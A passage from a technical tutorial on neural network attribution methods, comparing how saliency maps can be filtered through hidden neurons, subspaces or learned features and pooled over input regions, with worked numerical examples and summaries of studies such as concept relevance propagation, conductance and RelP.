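Let s be the list of signals that arrive at the chosen layer and B the rest of the backward pass, so that the full map is B(s). A mask m splits the signals into a part that it keeps, m·s, and a part that it discards, (1 − m)·s. The two filtered maps add up to the full map if:

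B(s) = B(m·s) + B((1 − m)·s)

This is true for every mask if B is linear, meaning that the map for a sum of two signals is the sum of their maps and doubling the signal doubles the map. Only the part of the backward pass below the chosen layer has to be linear, because the full map and the filtered maps share everything above it.

Backpropagation is linear in this sense. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out in *Salient deconvolutional networks* that this is true even when the layer is not linear in its input. The forward pass has already determined whether a ReLU multiplies the backward signal by 1 or 0, and to which position a max-pooling layer sends the signal. Multiplying the gradient by the input at the end keeps the calculation linear.

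Relevance propagation is linear for a similar reason. Each neuron passes on fractions of its relevance that depend only on the forward pass, so doubling its relevance doubles every share it passes on. The basic, epsilon and alpha-beta rules have this property, and so do the rules for attention and softmax in AttnLRP.

By linearity, the filtered maps add up to the full map even when relevance is not conserved. Under the epsilon rule with ε = 1, the map filtered to h₁ is (1.88, 5.63, −1.88) and the one filtered to h₂ is (0.67, −2, −1.33). They add up to the full map, (2.54, 3.63, −3.21), which sums to only 2.96, while the output is 5. Biases can also break conservation. If h₁ has a bias of 1, it contributes 12 to the output, but its filtered map under the basic rule is still (3, 9, −3), which sums to 9. The remaining 3 comes from the bias, and the filtered maps still add up to the full map.

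The backward ReLU of deconvolution and guided backpropagation is not linear. Suppose neurons p and q in the chosen layer send signals of 2 and −1 to the same active neuron in the layer below, which passes its signal to one pixel through a weight of 1. In the full pass, the lower neuron receives 2 − 1 = 1, and the pixel scores 1. When the user filters to p, the lower neuron receives 2 and the pixel scores 2. When the user filters to q, the lower neuron receives −1, which the backward ReLU sets to zero, so the pixel scores 0. The filtered scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

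With signals of 1 and −2, the pixel scores 0 in the full map but 1 in the map filtered to p. A filtered map can therefore highlight pixels that are blank in the full map.

The worked network has no ReLU between its hidden layer and its inputs, so this problem does not arise there. Its filtered maps are:

| Method | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Through h₃ | Sum | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (9, 9, 9) | (1, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | (10, 10, 13) | (16, 4, 25) |
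| Gradient times input | (3, 9, −3) | (1, −3, −2) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 6, −5) | (4, 6, −5) |
| Deconvolution | (3, 3, −3) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (4, 1, −3) | (4, 1, −3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (3, 3, −3) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 3, −3) | (3, 3, −3) |
| Relevance propagation, α = 1, β = 0 | (1.25, 3.75, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1.25, 3.75, 0) | (1.25, 3.75, 0) |
| Relevance propagation, α = 2, β = 1 | (5, 15, −10) | (5, −6, −4) | (0, 0, 0) | (10, 9, −14) | (10, 9, −14) |

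Linearity also reduces computation with gradient times input and relevance propagation, because a user who has a filtered map for each feature map of a layer can add these filtered maps to get the map for any group. Guided backpropagation generally needs a separate backward pass for each group.

### The two blanks in the table

The 2017 table has no tick in the filtering column for simple Taylor expansion or sensitivity analysis, but only sensitivity analysis lacks the tick because of a limit of the method.

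Simple Taylor expansion in the form of gradient times input filters exactly. The chain rule writes each entry of the gradient as a sum over the neurons of a hidden layer:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢ · ∂f/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Each term on the right is the part of input i's score that passes through neuron j. In ReLU networks without biases, these parts equal those from the basic rule of relevance propagation, which does get a tick. Simple Taylor expansion probably has a blank because Montavon and colleagues write it as a formula for the inputs alone, in which no hidden layer appears, while they present relevance propagation as a movement through the network's graph.

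Expansions around other root points also filter, but the result depends on the root point. The root point (1, 3, 2) gives the scores (0, 0, 5), of which (0, 0, 3) comes through h₁ and (0, 0, 2) through h₂. The contribution of h₂ is now positive because h₂ falls from 6 at the root point to 4 at the actual input, and a lower h₂ means a higher output.

In sensitivity analysis, the filtered scores do not generally add up to the full score, because the last step squares the gradient. The gradient splits into (3, 3, −3) through h₁ and (1, −1, −2) through h₂, which add up to (4, 2, −5). For x₁, the full score is (3 + 1)² = 16, while the filtered scores are 9 and 1. The missing 6 is the cross term, 2 × 3 × 1, which comes from both neurons together. For x₂, the cross term is −6, so the filtered scores of 9 and 1 add up to 6 more than the full score of 4. Absolute values add up only for inputs where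 the two parts have the same sign, here x₁ and x₃.

A map of squared, filtered gradients still shows how sensitive the output would be to each input if changes could reach the output only through the chosen neuron. To get parts that add up, one can multiply the filtered gradient by the full gradient instead of by itself. This gives (12, 6, 15) for h₁ and (4, −2, 10) for h₂, which sum to (16, 4, 25). The score of −2 means that when all inputs move a short distance along the gradient, the change in x₂ lowers the output through h₂. Because it is negative, this score can't be a squared sensitivity.

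The ticks for deconvolution and guided backpropagation are also questionable. You can mask their signals, but in a deep network the resulting maps generally don't add up to the full map. If filtering means splitting a map into its parts, simple Taylor expansion deserves a tick more than either of them.

### Neurons that lower the output

h₂ lowers the output of the worked network by 4, but guided backpropagation gives it an empty filtered map, because the backward ReLU discards the signal of −1 that arrives there. Springenberg and colleagues intended this. They wanted a picture of what activates a neuron, and therefore blocked the signals of neurons that reduce its activation.

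The empty map for h₂ is misleading as an explanation of the output, because h₃, which was inactive and contributed nothing, gets the same map. Deconvolution is even more confusing, since it gives h₂ an empty map and h₃ a map of (1, −2, 0). Relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0 also gives h₂ an empty map, because it discards negative contributions at the output. Gradient times input, the basic rule, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 all give h₂ nonempty maps.

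In deeper networks, the backward ReLU can also hide neurons that support the output. Suppose a neuron suppresses a second neuron that lowers the output. The first neuron then raises the output indirectly, and its gradient is positive. But guided backpropagation discards the negative signal at the second neuron, so nothing reaches the first by this route.

To see negative evidence with guided backpropagation, a user can start with −1 at the output instead of 1. The signals at the hidden neurons are then −3, 1 and −1. The method keeps only the 1 at h₂, and the map is (−1, 1, 2). Starting at h₂ gives the same map, but only the pass from the output shows that h₂ is evidence against the prediction. Starting at the neuron has another drawback for these methods. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the picture hardly changes when they choose a different neuron in a deep layer.

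### Conductance

Gradient times input can miss a neuron whose effect has saturated, a problem that Integrated Gradients avoids. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, filter Integrated Gradients in the same way that the chain rule filters gradient times input. They call the part that passes through a neuron its conductance. For a neuron h, an input x and a reference point x′, the conductance from input i is:

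Condᵢ(h) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂xᵢ dα

The derivatives are evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), which moves from the reference point x′ to the input x as α rises from 0 to 1. A neuron's total conductance is the sum of the values for all input variables. The conductance of a feature map is the sum over its neurons.

With zero as the reference point, conductance in the worked network is the same as filtered gradient times input, since the gradient is constant along the line. A reference point in a different linear region gives a more interesting result. At (3, 1, 3), the output is zero, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 4 and h₃ is 1. On the way to (1, 3, 1), h₃ falls to zero after a sixth of the distance and stays there. The conductances are:

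| Neuron | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| h₂ | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| h₃ | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | −8.33 | 3.33 | 10 | 5 |

The total is 5, the full difference in output, whereas the simple Taylor scores for this root point summed to zero. h₃ is inactive at the input but has a conductance of −1 because switching it off lowered the output by 1. h₂ has a total of zero because its value is the same at both ends of the line, but its map still contains nonzero scores because the inputs raised and lowered it by equal amounts.

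Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with three simpler scores: the neuron's activation, the gradient times the activation, and an earlier measure called internal influence. Activation can't show the direction of an effect, because a ReLU neuron that lowers the output still has a positive value. Internal influence averages the gradient at the neuron along the line but leaves out the change in the neuron's value, so it can have the wrong sign. If a neuron computes y = −x and the output is y, an input of 1 gives an output of −1, but the neuron's internal influence is +1.

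In their example of saturation, a neuron has the value y = 2x and the output stops rising at 1. The paper prints the output as max(y, 1), but only min(y, 1) fits this description. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation attributes nothing to y, while conductance attributes the full output of 1 to it. Another example is meant to show that gradient times activation can overshoot when the output is max(y − 1, 0). It uses an input just below 1, where the gradient is zero, but the overshoot occurs just above 1. At y = 1.1, the output and the conductance are both 0.1, but gradient times activation is 1.1.

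They also tested the scores on two real networks. One was Inception, an image classifier, in which they scored 5,484 convolutional filters. The other judged whether a review was positive or negative and had 256 filters. For 100 inputs to each network, they removed important filters one at a time and compared the scores with the drop in the output. The average correlations were:

| Score | Image network | Review network |
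|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation did best, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours it, because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. Their objection is fair, but it also means the test can't show that conductance is better.

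Removing several filters together, in order of conductance, changed the image network's predicted label after an average of 3.7 filters. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than 10. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 images.

Their other test is more independent. They took four sets of five image labels, chose the filters with the highest scores for those labels, and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. Across the four sets, its accuracy was:

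| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Conductance led clearly with 5 filters and narrowly with 20. The test sets had only about 20 images per label, so the three-point difference may not mean much.

The maps over the inputs helped explain what some filters do. One filter in the image network had high conductance for glare in several unrelated photographs, and another for red regions. In the review network, almost every filter contributed to either positive or negative judgements, but not both. Three filters had high conductance for the words "not good", and in about 4,000 other sentences they mostly picked out negations and weakened praise, with some errors.

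### Neuron integrated gradients

Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute, which is why they used only 100 images for the removal test. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, show that the total for each neuron has a simpler form. As α rises, each input changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Multiplying these rates by ∂h/∂xᵢ and adding them up gives the rate at which the neuron itself changes, dh/dα. The sum over the inputs therefore disappears:

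Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h · dh/dα dα

This is Integrated Gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's values take as the input moves. Shrikumar and colleagues call it neuron integrated gradients. A program divides the line into n steps and adds up, for each step, the gradient at the neuron times the change in the neuron's value:

Cond(h) ≈ Σₖ ∂f/∂h(xₖ) · (h(xₖ) − h(xₖ₋₁))

In the example with the reference point (3, 1, 3), two steps are enough. h₁ rises from 1 to 2 to 3 and its gradient is always 3, so its total is 3 + 3 = 6. h₃ falls from 1 to 0 and stays there, which gives −1.

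The shortcut gives one number for each neuron, but not a map over the inputs. To get the map for a chosen neuron, a program can mask the gradient at the hidden layer at every step, propagate it back to the input, average the results and multiply by x − x′.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a black image as the reference. In each of two convolutional layers, they picked the tenth of the neurons whose values differed most from the reference and reset them to their reference values. They then compared the change in the output with the change that the neurons' scores predicted. The mean errors and running times were:

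| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

DeepLIFT, an earlier method from Shrikumar, Kundaje and a colleague, compares each neuron's value with its value at the reference point and needs no integration. With its default rules, it was the most accurate method, especially in the second layer, and about 37 times as fast as neuron integrated gradients with 10 steps. But it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function if their internal structures differ.

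Using 100 steps instead of 10 didn't reduce the error, so the error doesn't come from a coarse approximation of the integral. It probably comes from the test itself. Although the scores of a whole layer must add up to the difference in output, the scores of a tenth of its neurons need not predict how the output changes when only those neurons change. The single gradient did just as well in this network with much less computation, but Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against it in most cases because of saturation.

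### Connections that bypass the chosen layer

Filtered maps can add up to the full map only if every path from the input to the output goes through the chosen layer. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a signal around one or more layers and add it back later. Residual networks and transformers have them around nearly every block.

Suppose x₁ in the worked network also has a direct connection to the output with a weight of 2. The output rises from 5 to 7, and gradient times input gives (6, 6, −5). The maps through the three hidden neurons still add up to (4, 6, −5), so 2 units of x₁'s score are missing. The hidden layer's conductances also leave out this contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues state that the conductances of any hidden layer add up to the difference in output, but their proof writes the gradient as a sum over the neurons of that layer, which omits any path that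 bypasses the layer.

In practice the error may go the other way. A program that masks the signal in the chosen layer usually leaves the skip connection open, so the bypassing signal ends up in every filtered map:

| Mask keeps | Skip connection blocked | Skip connection open |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (3, 9, −3) | (5, 9, −3) |
| h₂ | (1, −3, −2) | (3, −3, −2) |
| h₃ | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Sum | (4, 6, −5) | (10, 6, −5) |

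With the connection open, the filtered maps sum to 11 instead of 7. Even the inactive h₃ appears to contribute through x₁. Applying a mask of all zeros reveals the error, because it should return an empty map but here returns (2, 0, 0).

One remedy is to treat the skip connection as a separate group. The map computed with an all-zero mask then shows the skip connection's contribution, and if the backward pass is linear, subtracting this map from each of the others corrects them. Another remedy is to apply the mask after the paths rejoin, where it covers the whole signal. However, a neuron there combines what the last block added with what earlier layers passed along, so its filtered map no longer describes a single layer. Networks with parallel branches have the same bypass problem when the chosen layer lies in only one branch.

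### Software

Captum has tools for both operations, but their names can be confusing. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* divides the methods into primary, layer and neuron attribution. Primary attribution scores how much each input contributes to the output, layer attribution scores how much each neuron in a hidden layer contributes to the output, and neuron attribution scores how much each input contributes to the activation of one hidden neuron.

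Most of the neuron methods start at the neuron. For example, Captum's NeuronDeconvolution and NeuronGuidedBackprop take a neuron's position, such as channel 4, row 1, column 2, and show what excites it. NeuronConductance instead starts at the output and keeps only what passes through the neuron. According to Captum's *Layer Attribution*, LayerConductance gives the total for every neuron in a layer, and NeuronConductance breaks down one neuron's total by input.

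The method that Shrikumar and colleagues call neuron integrated gradients corresponds to Captum's LayerConductance. Captum's *API Reference* uses the name Neuron Integrated Gradients for a different method, which applies Integrated Gradients to the neuron's own value and ignores the network's output. It also lists Layer LRP, Layer Gradient X Activation and Internal Influence, which score hidden neurons but don't produce filtered maps over the inputs.

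The main tool for filtered relevance maps is zennit-crp, an extension of Zennit that applies the mask within a single backward pass. The DNA study used it in 2026 with a network designed to suit relevance propagation. The researchers left out max-pooling layers and avoided batch normalisation because they found that it distorted the relevance scores.

Gradient times input needs no special package. In PyTorch, a user can attach a short function to the chosen layer to multiply its gradient by the mask, then run the usual backward pass and multiply the resulting input gradient by the input. For h₁ of the worked network, this returns (3, 9, −3).

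## Using both at once: which feature counts, and where

Summing each filtered map over groups of inputs gives a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each group. Under the basic rule of relevance propagation, the worked network has this table:

| Through | A (x₁ and x₂) | B (x₃) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| h₂ | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | −5 | 5 |

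Pooling alone gives the bottom row. Filtering alone, followed by a sum over all inputs, gives the right-hand column. The individual cells show how x₃ lowers the output by 5, which neither the row nor the column shows. It reduces h₁, which supports the output, and this lowers the output by 3. It also increases h₂, which counts against the output, and this lowers the output by another 2. Group A adds 12 to the output through h₁ but subtracts 2 because it also increases h₂.

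The totals can't replace the cells, because different tables can share the same totals. If h₁ had the cells 9 and 0 and h₂ had 1 and −5, every total would stay the same, but x₃ would act only through h₂. A user therefore has to compute the cells, using one masked backward pass for each neuron or feature map.

The cells add up to the output only if the method conserves the output and its filtered maps add up to the full map. Gradient times input meets both conditions in ReLU networks without biases and gives the same table as the basic rule, although the 2017 comparison leaves its filtering entry blank. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives 20 and −10 for h₁ and −1 and −4 for h₂, which also add up to 5. Guided backpropagation gives 6 and −3 for h₁ and zeros everywhere else, so its table omits the evidence that passes through h₂ and counts against the output.

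In the earlier example of a sheep in a meadow, the rows might be a wool feature map and a grass feature map, and the columns the animal and its surroundings. A high score for the grass map in the surroundings would support the suspicion that the meadow influenced the label. A high score on the animal would suggest that the map responds to more than grass.

### Conditions on layers

The 2017 tutorial mentions filtering only briefly. Achtibat and colleagues developed it into a method for large image networks, concept relevance propagation. The user sets conditions, such as the class "dog" at the output and a channel that responds to fur in a hidden layer. The method then runs relevance propagation with one extra factor:

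R_{j←k} = (aⱼwⱼₖ / z_k) · δ_k · R_k

The mask δ_k is 1 for every neuron in layers without a condition. Channels in the same layer's condition combine like "or", and conditions in different layers combine like "and".

The result is a score Rᵢ(x|θ) for each input i, where x is the image and θ the set of conditions. Achtibat and colleagues pool these scores in two ways:

R(x|θ) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x|θ)

R_I(x|θ) = Σ_{i in I} Rᵢ(x|θ)

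The upper sum covers the whole image and measures how much the channel contributed to the output. The lower sum covers only a region I, so it fills one cell of the table. For h₁ in the worked network, the sum is 9 over all inputs and 12 over group A. A region's sum can be higher than the whole image's because scores outside the region can be negative.

Summing over the channels of a lower layer instead of the pixels shows which simpler features a higher channel depends on in a given image. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, one late channel of the image network VGG-16 seemed to respond to animals on branches. Its relevance came partly from lower channels for horizontal wood and brown, knobby surfaces, and partly from channels for colourful feathers and threads.

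Another photograph shows a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary relevance map highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but it can't show whether the network responded to colour or shape. Achtibat and colleagues found that maps for bird photographs nearly always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. In the filtered maps, the relevance was on the head for channels for a red spot and for black eyes, on the body for two channels for dots, and on the wings for a channel for long dots and stripes. The pooled scores showed that the dotted texture mattered most.

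The researchers turn such a table into a picture, which they call a concept atlas, by dividing the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and colouring each patch by the channel with the highest pooled relevance there. For the flicker, they also looked at the second-highest channel in each patch and found the red-spot channel in the tail, where the bird has a small red stripe.

### Choosing pictures that show what a channel does

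People choose names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" by looking at example images. These are usually the images in a collection that activate a channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a chosen class. They either sum the relevance over the channel's positions or take the highest value, then use the filtered map to hide the irrelevant parts of each example.

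Activation and relevance can lead to different examples because relevance also depends on what later layers do with the signal. In the worked network, h₂ has a higher activation than h₁ (4 versus 3) but a lower relevance (−4 versus 9).

The worked network also shows a weakness in the search. Under the basic rule, the relevance of h₂ is always −h₂, so the search would return inputs where h₂ is inactive, and a user couldn't learn from them what h₂ responds to. For a neuron that counts against a class, a user needs the inputs with the most negative relevance.

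Relevance can also separate channels that look redundant. Achtibat and colleagues studied four channels of a VGG-16 network that all responded to buttons and keys, often on the same parts of an image. For the class "remote control", two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, while a channel for typical keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels because of their similar activations would have lost the features that the network uses to tell these objects apart.

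### A watermark shared by several classes

Achtibat and colleagues used both filtering and pooling to trace a flaw in a VGG-16 network with batch normalisation. For a photograph of a safe, the relevance map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the image had a watermark. They selected this region and ranked the channels of a late layer by their pooled relevance in it, and channel 361 came second. The images that most strongly activated the top channels suggested that these channels respond to white strokes, but the images chosen by relevance showed that the network mainly uses them to detect written characters.

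The researchers then set the 20 most relevant channels for the watermark to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its top four classes. The watermark channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them. This result comes from one photograph and all 20 channels together, so it does not measure the effect of channel 361 alone. In another case, the network depended strongly on such an artefact.

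Achtibat and colleagues also searched in reverse, from the channel to the classes that use it. Channel 361 had high relevance in images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets, can openers and safes, and filtered maps confirmed that it was responding to similar watermarks, many of them faint enough for people to miss easily. But the same channel also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. Removing the channel could therefore damage good predictions, so they suggest correcting only the affected classes.

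### A test with people

To find out whether such explanations help people without expert knowledge, Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and had to decide whether it had influenced the prediction. Each of five explanation methods had its own group of 25 people, recruited through an online work platform. Some of the results were:

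| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM, which came second, produces a coarse map from the feature maps and gradients of a late convolutional layer. The other two methods were ordinary relevance propagation and SHAP, which estimates contributions with a formula from game theory. Guessing would give 50 percent in both columns, so the Integrated Gradients maps hardly helped.

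Participants' own impressions did not reliably reflect how well they did. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77 percent, followed by the concept relevance propagation group at about 76 percent. Integrated Gradients and ordinary relevance propagation had the highest ratings for clarity, and concept relevance propagation had the lowest. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that its larger amount of information may have overwhelmed some people.

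The study can't show how much of the advantage came from filtering, because the concept relevance propagation group also saw example images, while the other groups saw only one map. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, which made the task easier than discovering an unknown one. Even with the best method, participants wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no influence.

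### Neurons with several meanings

A row of the table is easy to interpret if its neuron responds to one thing. Channel 361 responds to at least three: watermarks, whiskers and webs. These all have thin pale lines, but other neurons respond to inputs with no obvious connection. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In 2023 this was a common reason to stop trying to interpret single neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are polysemantic.

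Polysemanticity is a smaller problem for filtered maps than for the names people give to channels. If a channel responds to watermarks in one photograph and a puma's whiskers in another, each filtered map still correctly shows what passed through the channel in that photograph. The mistake is to label the channel "watermark" and then apply that label to the puma photograph. A map becomes mixed only when one image contains more than one thing the channel responds to, and pooling can then help. If a photograph shows a spider's web with a watermark in the corner, separate sums over the web and the corner show how much each contributed through the channel.

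Pooling by region doesn't help if both patterns cover the same pixels. It also doesn't help if the network spreads one concept over many neurons, because then no single row contains it. In these cases, one can replace the neurons with other features.

### Filtering by direction instead of by neuron

The values of a layer with three neurons form a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, rotate these axes. They insert a step that converts the layer's values to the new axes and back, so the network's output stays the same. Between the two conversions, they can filter by a new axis, or by a group of axes that form a subspace, as one filters by neuron.

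Let a be the list of the layer's values and c the list of relevances divided by values. If the columns of U_k are the axes of subspace k, the relevance that passes through it is:

R_k = (U_kᵀa) · (U_kᵀc)

Each bracket converts a list to the new axes, and the dot between them is the dot product. In the worked network, a is (3, 4, 0) and c is (3, −1, 0). With the original axes, the formula gives 3 × 3 = 9 for h₁ and 4 × (−1) = −4 for h₂, as before. The relevances of all subspaces add up to the same total under any rotation.

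Chormai and colleagues propose two ways to choose the axes. The simpler one, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the direction with the highest average relevance over many images of a class. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the direction in which the values are largest on average, even if the output hardly depends on it. PRCA has an exact solution, the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ.

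For the single input (1, 3, 1), the most relevant direction is about (0.95, 0.30, 0), a mixture of h₁ and h₂. It gives a new table:

| Through | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant direction | 11.3 | −0.9 | 10.4 |
| Everything else | −1.3 | −4.1 | −5.4 |
| Total | 10 | −5 | 5 |

The groups have the same totals as in the table for neurons, because the rotation changes only the rows. The new direction collects more than twice the output, while most of the evidence against the prediction falls in the remaining directions. A map filtered through such a direction shows clearly what supports a prediction but omits most of what counts against it.

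Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA by covering image patches in order of relevance and recording how fast the output fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve means a better ranking of the patches. On a VGG-16 network with relevance propagation, the area was 5.36 for the PRCA direction, 5.97 for the unfiltered map, 7.67 for the most relevant feature map, 7.92 for ordinary principal component analysis and 9.28 for a random direction. The PRCA direction alone therefore ranked the patches better than the whole layer. The researchers think negative signals in the full map hide some mildly relevant features. PRCA was the best single direction in all six combinations of network, data and explanation method, but it beat the unfiltered map in only two.

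Their other method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several subspaces. It searches for subspaces that each have very high relevance in some images and that share the total relevance fairly evenly. For the class "basketball", four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

Chormai and colleagues checked that the parts highlight different things by covering patches according to all four maps at once. DRSA scored 2.81 on the same network, compared with 3.36 for subspaces built from channels with known concepts and 4.07 for random subspaces. These scores can't be compared with the unfiltered map's 5.97, because four maps can cover up to four patches for each one that a single map covers. A version of DRSA that ignores how the output responds to the layer scored 3.20 on this network and tied with the full method on a newer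 one.

The pooled score of a subspace can also be used to correct a prediction. The VGG-16 network partly recognised cartons by a watermark of Chinese characters, which one of four subspaces for the class "carton" captured. Chormai and colleagues put watermarks on a quarter of the images in four similar classes, such as crates and envelopes, which lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 percent. They then measured the relevance through the watermark subspace, took the amount above its average for cartons and subtracted it from the carton score. This raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points, but those images had to be made first. The subtraction changes only the carton score, so other classes can still use the feature, as Achtibat and colleagues recommended for channel 361.

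Subspaces can also reveal what classes have in common. In a network that distinguishes six kinds of butterfly, one of eight subspaces responded to white dots, which appear on both monarchs and admirals. Another responded to yellow surfaces and had high relevance for ringlets and sulphurs. An orange and black texture was specific to monarchs.

### Learned features and relevance patching

Language models have a similar problem with mixed neurons. An MLP, a block of ordinary neurons, follows each attention layer. Many researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's values as a much longer list of features, instead of rotating the layer's axes. For any one input, nearly all the features are zero, and the autoencoder rebuilds the layer's values from the few that are not.

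Filtering by these features works as before, but the table needs an extra row for the autoencoder's error. The autoencoder never rebuilds the values perfectly, and some relevance passes through the error. Without that row, the table would sum to the wrong total, as it would if a skip connection were left out.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use relevance propagation to find which parts of a language model matter. The most direct way to do this is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies the value of one component from the second run into the first and measures how the output changes. This requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each change in value by the gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with c, the relevance of a value divided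 by the value itself:

score = (value for the other prompt − value for this prompt) · c

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the worked network, h₁ falls from 3 to 1 if the other input is (3, 1, 3), so its score is (1 − 3) × 3 = −6. Setting h₁ to 1 by hand lowers the output from 5 to −1, the same change. In a language model the score is only approximate, because later layers are not linear.

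Each component of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues sum the scores over each list, giving one number for each layer and token position. The score covers only what reaches the output through that component, so the method filters as well as pools. Attention layers move information between positions, so a component's score at one position can depend on words elsewhere in the prompt. To find which words contributed to the score, one has to continue the backward pass to the input.

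RelP was tested on 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives something to another. One example is "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The other prompt in each pair swapped the two roles. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and only 0.006 for attribution patching. The gradient does badly partly because of the model's normalisation layers, for which relevance propagation has special rules. RelP also did better in the other seven models, although its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

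RelP also works with learned features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied it to the small language model Pythia-70M on the task of matching a verb to its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They kept the highest-scoring features and set the others to their average values. About 100 features recovered most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons recovered only half. RelP found sets of features about as good as those that Integrated Gradients needed ten steps to find. When the researchers removed the autoencoders' errors from the main signal between layers, performance collapsed, so a good part of the calculation was not captured by the named features.

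### From neurons to chains of reasoning

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later disputed this advantage of learned features over neurons. They ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. They argue that earlier comparisons wrongly represented neurons by an MLP's outputs, which mix its neurons, instead of by the neurons' own activations. Switching to the activations made the set of neurons needed about 100 times smaller. With RelP in place of Integrated Gradients, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and the remaining gap to learned features closed.

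Arora and colleagues also measure how relevance flows between neurons. The flow from neuron s to neuron t is:

flow = (contribution of s to t / value of t) · relevance of t

This is the share from the basic rule. In the worked network, x₂ contributes 3 to h₁, which has a value of 3 and a relevance of 9. The flow is therefore 3/3 × 9 = 9, the same as x₂'s score in the map filtered to h₁. In a deep model, one neuron can also influence another through neurons in between. Arora and colleagues block those indirect paths, so each flow measures only a direct connection. Drawing the neurons as points and the flows as arrows gives an attribution graph.

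Arora and colleagues used such a graph to study the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Anthropic researchers had found separate features for these steps in 2025, using a learned replacement for the MLPs. Arora and colleagues looked for the steps in Llama's own neurons. They kept every neuron that scored at least 0.5 percent of the total for the model's five most likely next tokens, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

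They then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor to see whether the answer changed as expected. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state instead. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

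These experiments are stronger evidence than the graph alone, because they change the model's calculation and check the result. But the groups still depend on human judgement. The researchers left out more than nine tenths of the graph's neurons when forming the groups, and chose the factor separately for each group. They acknowledge that a fairly complete graph has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Pooling the scores of neurons with similar roles would make the graph smaller, but this requires a reliable way to tell which neurons belong together.

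### How many meanings a neuron has

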